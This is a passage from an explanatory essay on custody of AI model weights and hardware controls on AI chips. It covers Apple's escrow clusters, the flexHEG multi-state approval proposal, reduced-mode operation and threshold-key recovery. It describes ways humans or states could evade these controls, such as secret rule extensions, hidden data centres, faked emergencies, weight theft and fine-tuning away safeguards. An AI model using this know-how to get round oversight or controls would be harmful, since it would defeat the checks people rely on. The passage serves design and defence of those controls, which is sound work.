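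5. The device uses the record to unlock the keys to the keychain, then downloads and decrypts the passwords.

After several failed attempts, the cluster locks the record, and the customer has to call Apple Support to get more. After ten failures in total, the cluster destroys the record.

The limit on guesses lets a short code protect a lot of data. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Without the limit, a computer could quickly try all million codes.

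The majority rule makes the limit harder to tamper with. In a cluster of five modules, an attacker who erased the count in one would gain nothing, because the other four would still enforce the limit. The rule also lets recovery continue if one or two modules fail. But the modules are not independent keyholders, since Apple owns them all and one programming error could make them all miscount.

The attempt limit would offer little protection if Apple's staff could change it. It is set in the modules' firmware, their built-in software, and changing that firmware required special administrative cards, which Apple says it has destroyed. If anyone tries to alter the firmware or extract the cluster's private key, the cluster deletes that key.

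### The price of rules that nobody can change

Destroying the cards protects customers from Apple employees who are dishonest or acting under a court order. It also prevents sensible exceptions. A customer who fails ten times can't get an eleventh attempt, even if they can prove their identity and now have the right code. Apple also couldn't fix a firmware mistake on an existing cluster. A false alarm could make a cluster delete its key, which would make every escrow record that depends on the key unreadable.

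Apple can accept this because the escrow record is a backup. When a cluster loses its key, Apple tells the affected customers, and anyone who still has a working device can enrol again. Customers lose their passwords only if they lose their devices before enrolling again.

A self-erasing device could suit the recovery key to a model's weights for the same reason, provided that the main quorum still works and its members learn of the erasure. Suppose that each year the device has a 1% chance of erasing the recovery key, and the main quorum has an independent 1% chance of permanently losing too many shares. If nobody notices an erasure, the chance of losing the weights within ten years is about 1 in 220. If the device alerts the keyholders and they replace the recovery key within 30 days, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000.

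The same design would be reckless for the only key, as it would for secure weight modules that held every copy of a model.

Apple's promise is also limited, because destroying the cards protects only the escrow records already in a cluster. Apple writes the software on its customers' phones, so it could presumably send future records to new clusters with looser rules. The British government has been trying to influence that kind of decision.

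### Britain's demand for access to iCloud

The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that is separate from keychain escrow. It keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on the customer's devices. Customers must set up a recovery key or recovery contact before turning it on, because Apple can no longer help them if they lose access.

In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Appealing against UK 'Back Door' Order, Tribunal Confirms*, it reportedly also covered users outside Britain. Apple did not have the keys needed to comply. It stopped offering new customers in Britain the setting that left it without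 those keys, and repeated that it had never built a master key to its products and never would. The Record notes that the law would have forbidden Apple to cite such a notice as its reason for withdrawing the setting.

President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China, and the US director of national intelligence ordered a legal review. Britain then reportedly withdrew the notice and issued a second one limited to British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, to challenge the narrower demand.

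On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had refused for almost two years to confirm or deny this, but the judges found that officials had authorized briefings to newspapers. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also said anyone could get the answer from Google's chatbot.

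The contents of the notice are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One question is whether the government can use this power to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

New British customers still can't turn the setting on, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep using their iCloud accounts. Apple had not set a deadline, according to a MacRumors report of 19 November cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

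So, as far as the public knows, the design has protected existing users for almost two years. It has not protected new users, because their backups get the standard settings, under which Apple holds the keys and can answer a warrant. Martin concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature.

A government could put similar pressure on an AI developer by ordering it not to use outside custody for its next model, while leaving the existing model's keyholders alone. The existing weights would stay locked, but they would matter less each year as better models replaced them. The government could also order the developer to copy the weights from a machine where they were already decrypted, which needs no help from the keyholders.

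Such an order could be harder to detect than the one to Apple. Millions of British customers could see that a setting had disappeared, but nobody outside a developer would notice an extra copy of a key. The law may also forbid the developer from telling keyholders about the order, so the machines that handle decrypted weights should report any change in their software directly to keyholders in several countries.

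### Four questions about a recovery path for weights

Much of the 1997 argument was about the scale of a system with millions of users and thousands of agencies. A developer might have only a few models to protect, so a recovery service for weights could be small and deal with people it knows. The warnings about speed and secrecy still apply, because they concern one stolen or misused key as much as a million. Four questions help show which kind of recovery a proposal offers.

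| Question | Clipper | Apple's keychain escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | Investigators | The customer, using a password, a phone and a code |
| Who is told? | The escrow agencies, but not the callers | The customer, who has to take part |
| How fast does it work? | As soon as both agencies send their shares | As soon as a majority of modules agree |
| Who can change the rules? | The government | Nobody, on an existing cluster |

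Apple's recovery can be fast because the modules only have to check a code, whereas recovering weights requires judging the reasons for the request.

Deciding who may start a recovery is harder for weights than for passwords. A keychain belongs to the person it protects, so Apple can safely let that person start one. The developer owns the weights, but the keyholders are there partly to restrain the developer's executives. The developer should be able to ask for a recovery, but people it doesn't control should decide whether the shares are really lost.

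Every keyholder should be told about a recovery before it can succeed, including those who have refused a request or seem to have disappeared. Someone will propose an exception for national security. Keyholders should reject it because a conspirator would give the same reason, as in Forethought's example of a head of state demanding an unmonitored model. Secrecy also has little practical benefit here. Arbitrum's council kept its first freeze quiet because a warning would have let the thief move the money, but a dishonest keyholder who learns of a recovery still can't unlock the weights without a quorum.

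Recovery can usually be slow, because running copies of the model don't stop when shares go missing, and advance approvals can cover routine restarts. A waiting period of several weeks gives keyholders time to produce a share that everyone thought was lost, or to object. The wait helps only if they are watching, as the lapse of Liquid's time lock showed. A developer who asks for recovery within two hours is probably trying to avoid persuading the normal quorum.

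The developer could make the most important rules permanent, as Apple did. The duty to notify every keyholder and the minimum waiting period are good candidates, since an insider would most want to remove those. The list of approved software has to stay editable, or nobody could install a security patch.

Even if a device's rules can't be changed, a working quorum can move the data key to a new device with better rules and erase the old one. Once the quorum is lost, the keyholders are stuck with the old device's rules, including any mistakes, so they should rehearse a complete recovery with a dummy key before relying on the device. A rehearsal can also expose a defect like Clipper's, where data passed the automatic check but would have been useless for recovery.

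## A proposal for AI chips that need several states' approval

Apple could make the rules of its escrow clusters permanent because a password backup rarely needs new rules. Rules for AI systems would need frequent changes, and the people who approve the changes may disagree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this problem for rival governments. The proposal, called flexHEG, would add a processor to each advanced AI chip to enforce rules that several states have signed.

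FlexHEG would restrict what work a chip can do, whichever model is involved, and nobody would hold a share of a key to the model's weights. But Aarne and Petrie examine in detail what vetoes over AI systems could do, and how a system might keep running while the parties with vetoes argue. Keyholders for weights would face many of the same choices.

### How a chip would get its rules

A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which checks the chip's work and can block it. One rule might block training above a certain amount of computing unless the model has passed safety tests. Tampering with the enclosure could trigger a response that permanently disables the chip.

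The rules would arrive as software updates. Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration works like this:

1. Manufacturers put the public keys of a few approvers into each guarantee processor. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and a group of smaller states could share one place.
2. The processor accepts an update only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, which a clock in the device measures.
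4. If the chip has no valid update when the time runs out, it locks.
5. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current update.

Updates have to expire because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip, and could ignore a stricter rule or block a signal to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series, therefore says that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to refuse to renew a permission. The first updates might last only a month, so that approvers could fix bugs quickly.

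Requiring every signature prevents a coalition from writing rules to harm a rival. It also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules are. If four of five approvers want to ban a dangerous kind of training, the fifth can block it.

### How one refusal could stop everyone

Suppose three states must all approve each update, the current one expires on 31 March, and nobody can extend it. Two of the states want a new limit on training and the third won't sign. On 1 April every chip in the system locks, including those of the state that refused. Perhaps none of the three wanted this, but each can threaten a lockout to win concessions.

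A threat to refuse approval is more credible from a state that would lose less. A country with few AI chips can tolerate a shutdown better than one whose hospitals and banks depend on them. Aarne and Petrie are most worried about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign, and keep using its own.

They also use a simple model of two rival blocs to estimate when cheating pays. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning an AI race is worth U. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which happens with probability d if the blocs race. If the first bloc to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability p, cheating pays when

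U × (1 − d) × p > 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and d = 0.1 as reasonable values. The left side is then 1.35p, so cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if p is above about 74%. In an ordinary race, neither side could be so confident. But a bloc that could lock its rival's chips might put its chances at 90%. The left side would then be 1.35 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2, making cheating the better choice. The result depends heavily on U, which nobody can measure.

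Partly for this reason, they think an agreement that only verifies what each side is doing may be more stable than one that enforces rules on the chips. If one side finds out that the other has broken the agreement, it can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted. But both sides could then immediately start a dangerous race.

### Letting some approvers extend the old rules

The fifth step of the basic configuration is meant to prevent a disagreement from shutting down the chips. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some of them can keep the current rules in force. This also helps if an approver loses its signing key. If changing the rules requires unanimity, nobody could then change them, but the chips would keep working.

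It is difficult to choose how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, no approver can hold up the others. But if all the approvers learned of a new danger and signed a stricter update, one of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

Requiring more signatures makes this harder and brings back hostage-taking. With three approvers and a majority rule, an extension needs two signatures, so two approvers can collude and make demands of the third, which can't extend the rules alone. The two could avoid locking their own chips by signing an extension and giving it only to their own data centres, unless chips accepted only extensions that had been on a public list.

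| Signatures needed to extend, out of three | Approvers who could secretly keep the old rules | Approvers who could lock the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one | All three together |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | All three together | Any one |

Raising the fraction of states that must approve makes misuse harder but blocking easier, just as raising the threshold of a split key does. Lowering the fraction does the reverse.

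Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical measures against secret extensions. Chips could prove which version of the rules they are running and be blocked from returning to an older one. A state could still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit, then run them in a hidden data centre. Alternatively, approvers could keep their signing keys in devices that number every signature and block conflicting ones. The details of that design still need research.

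### Votes, fallbacks and limits on future rules

The states could replace unanimity with k-of-n voting, in which any k of the n votes can change the rules. One state could no longer block everyone, but a majority could target it. For example, the others could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or press a leading country to share its technology.

With five votes (n) and a threshold of four (k), a state needs two votes to avoid being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which would be one, but the other four votes would then meet the threshold. They expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, which would recreate the original problem. States might still accept majority voting if they were unsure who would be outvoted, or if they feared one country becoming too powerful.

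Chips could also switch to a restrictive "baseline ruleset" instead of locking when their update expires. The baseline could always allow work on clusters too small to be dangerous, and tasks that approvers had already judged safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards. The first report compares this to a bill of rights. A dispute would then stop research without shutting down ordinary services, and approvers might not need the power to extend updates.

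Nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so a security flaw in it would remain, as would any model on the permanent list that turned out to be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that it is hard to choose how strict the baseline should be. A generous baseline would weaken every later rule, and a very strict one would be little better than a locked chip. Major states would probably also reject a system that could confine them to the baseline indefinitely.

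Rules that limit future rules could protect states from abuse by a majority. David Dalrymple, who originated the idea of flexHEG, wants approvers to be able to permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Dalrymple (2025) also proposes that a quorum should be able to change its own membership.

According to the first report, limits on future updates are infeasible for early versions. Such limits would need a permanent layer of software that could recognise a forbidden rule, so engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely and get the program right the first time. It would be even harder to define what makes a rule unfairly harmful to one country. The states with power over the rules might also choose not to limit themselves.

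The simplest limit is a ratchet that only loosens the rules. Approvers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Nobody would have to fear an abusive new rule or a shutdown, but approvers could not respond to a newly discovered danger or make owners fix security flaws.

A ratchet makes the most sense if the first rules are very strict. After a serious AI accident, for instance, governments might block all large workloads on the new chips and add exceptions as they learned which were safe. Better algorithms could still eventually make workloads below the original limit dangerous.

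### When deadlock may be desirable

Aarne and Petrie also give the opposite view. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps its development should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. On this view, the power to stop the whole field is a reason to build the system, and the designers should not try to remove that power.

A veto would also give countries that are behind in AI some leverage. They could use it to negotiate a slower pace or a share of the technology before a leading country became too powerful to bargain with. Veto holders' ability to demand concessions in return for their consent was a nuisance in Argentina's debt talks, but here it would help distribute AI's benefits more equally.

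The argument is persuasive for work that can wait. If approvers wrongly delay a training run, they can approve it next month, but they may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model. The argument is much weaker for services that people already rely on, because shutting them down does harm from the first day. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest applying the veto to research chips, while the chips that run existing services fall back to a baseline.

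The argument also assumes that the veto covers nearly everyone. If a country can develop the same technology on chips outside the system, one approver's refusal holds back only the countries that joined. Older chips without guarantee processors would leave a large gap in coverage at first.

### How far the hardware has come

Nobody has built a chip that needs several governments' approval. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness, and found no prototype. One open problem is what to do when a required signatory doesn't respond.

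Aarne and Petrie's extension rule covers this only for rules that already exist. Some proposals would require approval for each training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes chips that would start a workload only after all parties had approved it. A new run has no earlier approval to extend, so if a party stays silent, either the run must wait or the others must be able to approve it without that party.

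*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a tougher lock, in which thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip would replace the single guarantee processor. Each circuit would control an essential function. A fresh licence gives the circuit an allowance, which falls with every operation, and the function stops when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of a large AI chip.

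This design could also cause a far larger lockout than any in the earlier cases. The circuits recognise only the public keys built into the silicon, so if someone destroyed every copy of the matching private keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring a quorum to use the keys. If the quorum required all five approvers, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing its key and all its backups, the annual chance of a permanent lockout would be 4.9%.

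Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. A three-month licence would leave more time to settle a dispute, but a chip's owner could also ignore a new safety rule for up to three months.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Chips would then keep running unless several parties agreed to stop them, whereas in the basic configuration without extensions they stop unless everyone agrees to continue.

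Any of these designs would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the new hardware to their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding devices to existing chips could be faster.

It is also unclear whether the hardware could resist a government. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use and rates 17 inadequate against a state that runs the model itself. The other three offer only partial protection. One of them is hardware that proves what software it is running, which a state might defeat by compromising the manufacturer's keys.

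### Continuing as before when keyholders disagree

Signatures let chip designers set a different threshold for each kind of decision, whereas a key split by Shamir's method has the same threshold for every use. Petrie and Aarne suggest, for example, that replacing the whole system could need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within fixed limits could need fewer signatures.

A developer that wants several thresholds for its weights could extend the earlier idea of approving restarts in advance. A hardware security module would check how many keyholders had signed each kind of approval.

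Suppose there are seven keyholders. Any five can approve a list of permitted uses for 90 days, and any three can extend the current list without changing it. The developer asks for a new list that would allow further training, and three keyholders refuse. The training has to wait for a fifth signature, but any three of the other four keyholders can extend the old list to keep a hospital service that uses the model going. Without the extension rule, the service could not restart after the old list expired, even though nobody objected to the service.

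This default gives an honest developer most of what it urgently needs but gives a conspirator very little. If a chief executive wanted an unmonitored copy, which the keyholders had not approved, complaining that they were obstructive would secure only the monitored uses that five keyholders had already accepted.

Secret extensions are easier to prevent with weights than with chips. After five keyholders approve a stricter list, three corrupt keyholders might try to extend the old list. The module can prevent this by storing the latest list's number and rejecting any older list. A developer might have only a few modules, whereas governments would have to enforce this rule on millions of chips, some of which might go missing. But a spare module that wasn't updated would still accept the old list, so keyholders need to know where every module is.

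Extensions should not override a cancellation, which any three of the seven could still make. Three holdouts could abuse this power, but they would have to sign a cancellation instead of failing to answer. Unlike silence, a signed cancellation can't be explained by a broken device, and the custody agreement can require a written reason with it.

The number of extensions also needs a limit, because a side that is content with the old list has no reason to negotiate if the list can be extended forever. If the model shut down at the limit, the other side could use the threat of a shutdown to press for concessions. It would be better to allow one or two extensions and then switch to a reduced mode.

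### What a reduced mode would need

In reduced mode, the model would keep answering requests from existing customers under the usual monitoring, and anything else would need a quorum's approval. Dalrymple describes a similar arrangement for states that share a model. Each state could run the model on its own hardware but not fine-tune it (adjust it with extra training), and the state that granted access could not revoke it. Access to a developer's model should not be permanent, because a service that seems safe today may turn out to be dangerous. Keyholders should still be able to cancel access and to use a separate off switch.

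The security module would need a reliable clock and memory that nobody can reset to an earlier state. A counter that measures only how much the machines have been used is a poor substitute for a clock, because a developer could save an approval for later by leaving the machines idle. Petrie and Aarne note that a chip's owner could save up running time in the same way.

The machines that run the model would need the protected memory and software checks that current AI chips offer. The module would release the data key only to approved software that can answer requests but has no training functions. But the developer has physical access to these machines, and Ansari notes that designers of protected memory generally don't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Keyholders would therefore also want seals, cameras and inspections, which are practical for a few data centres.

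Slow network connections could provide a second barrier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Text answers are tiny, but chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, so the slow link would hinder training across groups much more than sending answers.

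Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte per second, enough for more than 150,000 words of answers every second. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take almost 12 days to send, so a thief would need that long to copy it. Two groups of chips that had to exchange that much data after every training step could not usefully train together.

The slow link would not stop training inside one group. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, so 128 chips might well be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Training methods that exchange data less often also weaken the barrier. The proposal therefore has to rely mainly on the restriction on software, with the slow link as a backup.

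A reduced mode doesn't require a new kind of AI chip, so a developer could build one years before governments could replace the world's chips. The hardest part may be deciding what counts as further development. Aarne and Petrie observe that AI systems already appear to speed up the search for better algorithms, and a model can do that work just by answering questions. During a dispute over training, a developer could use the approved service to design its next model. If the keyholders want a pause in training to slow development, the list of approved uses must also limit the developer's use of the model for its own research.

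## A recovery procedure for model weights, worked through with numbers

A reduced mode can keep a service running while keyholders argue, but it can't restore a lost share. If three of seven keyholders lose their shares under a 5-of-7 rule, the four remaining shares are too few to unlock the weights, and the developer needs a recovery path. It is difficult to build one that a dishonest chief executive can't also use.

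No AI developer is known to have such a procedure, so the one here is an illustration. Any five of its seven keyholders can unlock the weights, and its probabilities are assumed rather than measured.

### The list of groups that can get in

Cryptographers call the list of all groups able to unlock a protected resource its access structure. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) describes a wallet as a list of key combinations, any one of which can unlock it. For a 5-of-7 rule, the list contains 21 groups of exactly five people, plus every larger group.

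A recovery path can only add to the list of groups that can unlock the weights, because the original groups keep their access. Anyone who wants to misuse the weights will choose whichever group is easiest to corrupt, so the arrangement is no safer than its weakest path.

Suppose each person has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning that they would help to misuse the weights, whether for money, out of loyalty or under threat. The chance that at least five of seven keyholders are corrupt is

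21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. The table shows what happens when the developer adds a second way in.

| Who can unlock the weights | Smallest groups on the list | Chance that a corrupt group can do it | Compared with 5-of-7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of seven keyholders | 21 | 6 in a million | 1 |
| The same, or one recovery officer | 22 | 5% | About 8,000 times |
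| The same, or three of a separate panel of five | 31 | 0.12% | About 190 times |
| The same, or five of a separate panel of seven | 42 | 12 in a million | 2 times |

The recovery officer adds only one group to the list but raises the risk by far the most, because the risk depends mainly on how few people the smallest group needs. The second panel of seven adds 21 groups but only doubles the risk.

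These figures are for the case where corrupt people find one another and cooperate, and no unencrypted copy exists. They also depend heavily on the 5% chance that each person is corrupt. At 10%, the recovery officer would multiply the risk by about 570 instead of 8,000. Eyal also assumes that keys fail independently, and lists the real failure rates and the links between failures as open questions. A shared cause that corrupted several keyholders at once could easily be a bigger risk than the 6 in a million.

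The general pattern holds whatever the exact numbers. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 77 published systems for recovering cryptographic keys, mostly for digital money. They found that helpers and backup devices can prevent permanent loss but also create openings for coercion, collusion and phishing. Eyal found realistic cases in which the owner of two keys is better off using only one.

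### Keeping the shares in working order

The best protection against lockout is to look after the existing shares, which requires no new ones. Suppose each share has a 5% chance of permanent loss every year. If nobody checked or replaced any, a 5-of-7 scheme would have a 58% chance of lockout within ten years. If keyholders tested their shares every quarter and replaced any that had failed, the chance would fall to about 1 in 360, or about 1 in 3,100 with monthly tests.

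Verifiable secret sharing issues shares with public check values, which make it possible to tell a good share from a bad one during testing. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) uses a version by the cryptographer Feldman, which hides each coefficient of Shamir's polynomial as an exponent.

The earlier 2-of-3 example shows how this works. The secret was 7, the slope was 3, and the shares were 10, 2 and 5, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Whoever creates the shares now also publishes

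2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8 (mod 23).

The first keyholder calculates 2¹⁰ = 12 from their own share and 13 × 8 = 12 from the published values. The results match, so the share is good. If they had received 9 instead of 10, they would have got 2⁹ = 6 and known something was wrong. The second keyholder does the same check with 2² = 4 and 13 × 8² = 4.

At realistic sizes, nobody can work back to the whole secret, as with the IACR's lost key. Herzberg and colleagues note that Feldman's version still leaks partial information, which a variant by Pedersen avoids.

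Their own contribution is proactive refresh, in which the keyholders regularly replace all the shares without changing the secret or ever assembling it. Each keyholder picks a random line that passes through zero at x = 0 and privately sends the others its values at their positions. Everyone adds what they receive to their old share. If the three keyholders pick slopes of 1, 5 and 9, these add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11. The new shares are

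10 + 4 = 3, 2 + 8 = 10, 5 + 12 = 6 (mod 11).

Any two of the new shares still give the secret 7. But a thief who stole the first keyholder's old share, 10, and the second keyholder's new share, also 10, would draw a flat line through them and get the wrong secret, 10. Herzberg and colleagues point out that with weekly refreshes, an attacker has a week to steal enough shares, instead of the whole life of the secret.

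The keyholders must also erase their old shares. A full set of five from the same period still works, even after a hundred refreshes.

Their protocol lets the remaining keyholders restore a colleague's lost share without anyone else seeing it, if enough good shares survive. But it assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the keyholders at any time, so with seven keyholders it supports at most a 4-of-7 rule. A 5-of-7 rule is meant to keep the secret even from four corrupt keyholders, who are a majority. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) addresses refreshing shares with a dishonest majority, which this scheme would need.

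An attacker might also try to disrupt a refresh by delaying messages, leaving some keyholders with useless shares. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a protocol that tolerates such delays. Meeting in person is probably simpler for seven people who can do so once a quarter.

### Replacing shares without opening the weights

Maintenance can't help if three shares are lost at once, perhaps because of one faulty update. The recovery path for that case should restore the quorum and nothing else.

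In this illustration, a hardware security module holds half of a recovery key. Five people who are not keyholders form a recovery panel and hold the other half under a 3-of-5 rule. Together, the two halves can decrypt a spare copy of the data key that protects the weights. Recovery takes six steps:

1. The developer or a keyholder reports that too few working shares remain, and three panel members agree that this seems to be true.
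2. Someone independent of the developer notifies all seven keyholders and publishes the notice. A 30-day wait begins.
3. During the wait, any three of the seven keyholders can cancel the recovery.
4. If they don't, three panel members confirm that the time has passed and enter their shares into the module.
5. The module creates a new key, wraps the data key with it and issues seven new shares. At most three may go to new people. The data key stays inside.
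6. Unlocking the weights still takes five keyholders.

Because of the last two steps, a corrupt panel can't use the model on its own. It would have to give seats to three accomplices and find two more corrupt people among the existing keyholders. The chance that the panel is corrupt is about 0.12%, and the chance that at least two of seven keyholders are corrupt is 4.4%. Multiplying these and adding the original 6 in a million gives a total risk of about 57 in a million, even if nobody objects. A panel that could open the weights directly would raise the risk to 1,160 in a million.

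The panel must not be able to replace three more keyholders the following month. The module could block a second recovery within a year of the first. An even safer design would have the seven keyholders choose their successors in advance, while the quorum still works, so that the panel doesn't choose the replacements.

Delays with a right to cancel are already common in digital finance. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues describe a recovery tool for Safe, a kind of shared wallet, that lets a chosen person propose new owners and lets the current owners cancel during a delay. Another wallet, Argent, lets a customer name guardians, such as friends. A majority of them can approve a recovery, and Argent then waits 48 hours before completing it. Bitcoin vaults, the basis for the designs in *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), similarly delay withdrawals so that they can be cancelled.

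A two-day wait may suit someone who has lost a phone, but a developer can wait much longer, and people are slow to act together. In a field study by Becerra Sanchez and colleagues, 18 people each gave five physical shares to friends and later had to collect three of them. Coordination could take days or weeks, even with nobody working against them.

The delay helps only if keyholders are paying attention. The next table assumes that each honest keyholder independently has the same chance of noticing an improper recovery and objecting to it.

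| Chance that an honest keyholder objects | Misuse risk if the panel can open the weights | Misuse risk if the panel can only replace three keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 in a million | 6 in a million |
| 80% | 18 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 50% | 320 in a million | 33 in a million |
| 0% | 1,160 in a million | 57 in a million |

If everyone pays attention, the recovery path adds almost nothing to the risk. If half of the honest keyholders miss the notice, a panel that could open the weights would make misuse about 50 times more likely, and one that could only replace keyholders about five times more likely. These figures exclude the risk of someone breaking into the module. An attacker who did would get half of the recovery key but would still need the panel's half.

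Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that many published designs explain how to recover but neglect the cleanup afterward. Cleanup matters because a share presumed lost may have been stolen. The old shares can still open any old copy of the wrapped data key, so the developer should destroy those copies, including any in backups. Encrypting the weights again with a fresh data key would protect new copies of the weights even if the developer missed an old copy of the wrapped key.

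### Silence and objection

Keyholders should be able to object without a working share. Each could have a separate signing device for objections, and could object in person if it failed. Making objections easy is safe because someone who steals an objection device can delay a recovery but can't read the weights.

With that arrangement, the 30-day wait separates people who can't help from people who won't.

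| Situation under the 5-of-7 rule | Can a quorum form now? | Objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shares lost, nobody opposed | No | 0 | Recovery goes ahead |
| All shares intact, three keyholders refuse | No | 3 | The refusers cancel it |
| One share lost, two keyholders refuse | No | 2 | Recovery goes ahead |
| Two shares lost, three keyholders refuse | No | 3 | The refusers cancel it |

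Recovery therefore overrides silence but never a full blocking set. Three lost shares don't object, and three people who refuse do.

Recovery in the third row does not override the two keyholders who refuse, because the other five could have unlocked the weights without them if all seven shares had been intact. The loss of one share gave the two a veto that the 5-of-7 rule was not meant to give them, and recovery removes it. They can still object and try to persuade a third keyholder to refuse.

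*Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) would treat this differently. It presents a way to remove a missing keyholder from a cryptocurrency wallet, and one of its rules is that a change must never reduce the power of anyone who is still active. Its example is a wallet that needs approval from three of four people. If the fourth disappears, the rule forbids switching to two of three, because that would take away the veto each remaining person has once all three must agree.

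Under that rule, a 5-of-7 scheme that lost three keyholders could only change to 4-of-4. That makes sense for joint owners of money, none of whom wants the others to spend it without them, but it would be a poor choice for weights because any one of the four could then hold out for payment. If seven working shares are restored instead, it still takes five keyholders to unlock the weights and three to block.

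### What it would take to override a refusal

Three keyholders can still block a legitimate request forever by refusing it. The module receives the same four approvals and three refusals whether the three refuse because they want money or because they have discovered a plot, so a rule that unlocks the weights in the first case will also unlock them in the second.

Any procedure that can override obstruction can also override a justified refusal. This is true even if somebody judges the refusers' reasons, because a conspirator could deceive, threaten or bribe that judge. A developer can only choose how often it is willing to let obstruction block a recovery and how often it is willing to override a justified refusal.

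One option is arbitration, in which an outsider hears both sides and can supply the missing fifth approval. Another is a larger supermajority, such as four keyholders plus all five members of the recovery panel, or nine people out of twelve. The third is to accept deadlock. As in the earlier comparison of holdouts, the table assumes that each person has a 5% chance of holding out against a proper request and a 40% chance of recognising well-hidden misuse and refusing.

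| If three keyholders refuse | Proper requests blocked by holdouts | Hidden misuse that gets through | Chance that a corrupt group can unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept deadlock | 1 in 266 | 42% | 6 in a million |
| Four keyholders and all five panel members can proceed | 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 6 in a million |
| Four keyholders and one arbitrator can proceed | 1 in 2,700 | 59% | 15 in a million |

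Using an arbitrator overcomes the most obstruction but also lets through the most misuse. An arbitrator who studied the evidence should recognise misuse more often than a keyholder who only glanced at the request. If the arbitrator recognised hidden misuse 80% of the time, 48% of it would get through instead of 59%. But the arbitrator is also one person whom a conspirator can try to influence, and the conspirator would know from the dispute exactly when to start.

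The supermajority looks surprisingly good because all five panel members would have to miss what three keyholders had seen. But this assumes that the members judge independently, and they may all be wrong if the developer shows them the same forged evidence.

For most models, accepting deadlock is the best choice, because holdouts would block fewer than one proper request in 250 and existing services can continue in reduced mode. A developer whose customers can't accept that could add the supermajority, but the keyholders should agree to it at the start. Nobody should be able to introduce an arbitrator during a dispute.

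### If someone fakes the emergency

An insider who can't persuade the keyholders might try to cut some of them off. Suppose two of the seven are corrupt and the insider cuts off three of the honest ones by stealing their devices, blocking their messages or having them arrested on a pretext. The insider then reports that three shares are lost. The two honest keyholders still in contact object, but it takes three keyholders to cancel the recovery.

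This attack moves the scheme from the top row of the misuse risk table towards the bottom one. It is also why recovery should only replace shares. If the panel is honest, the insider then only gets three keyholders replaced by others who are no more corrupt, and gains nothing if the panel returns the shares to their original owners.

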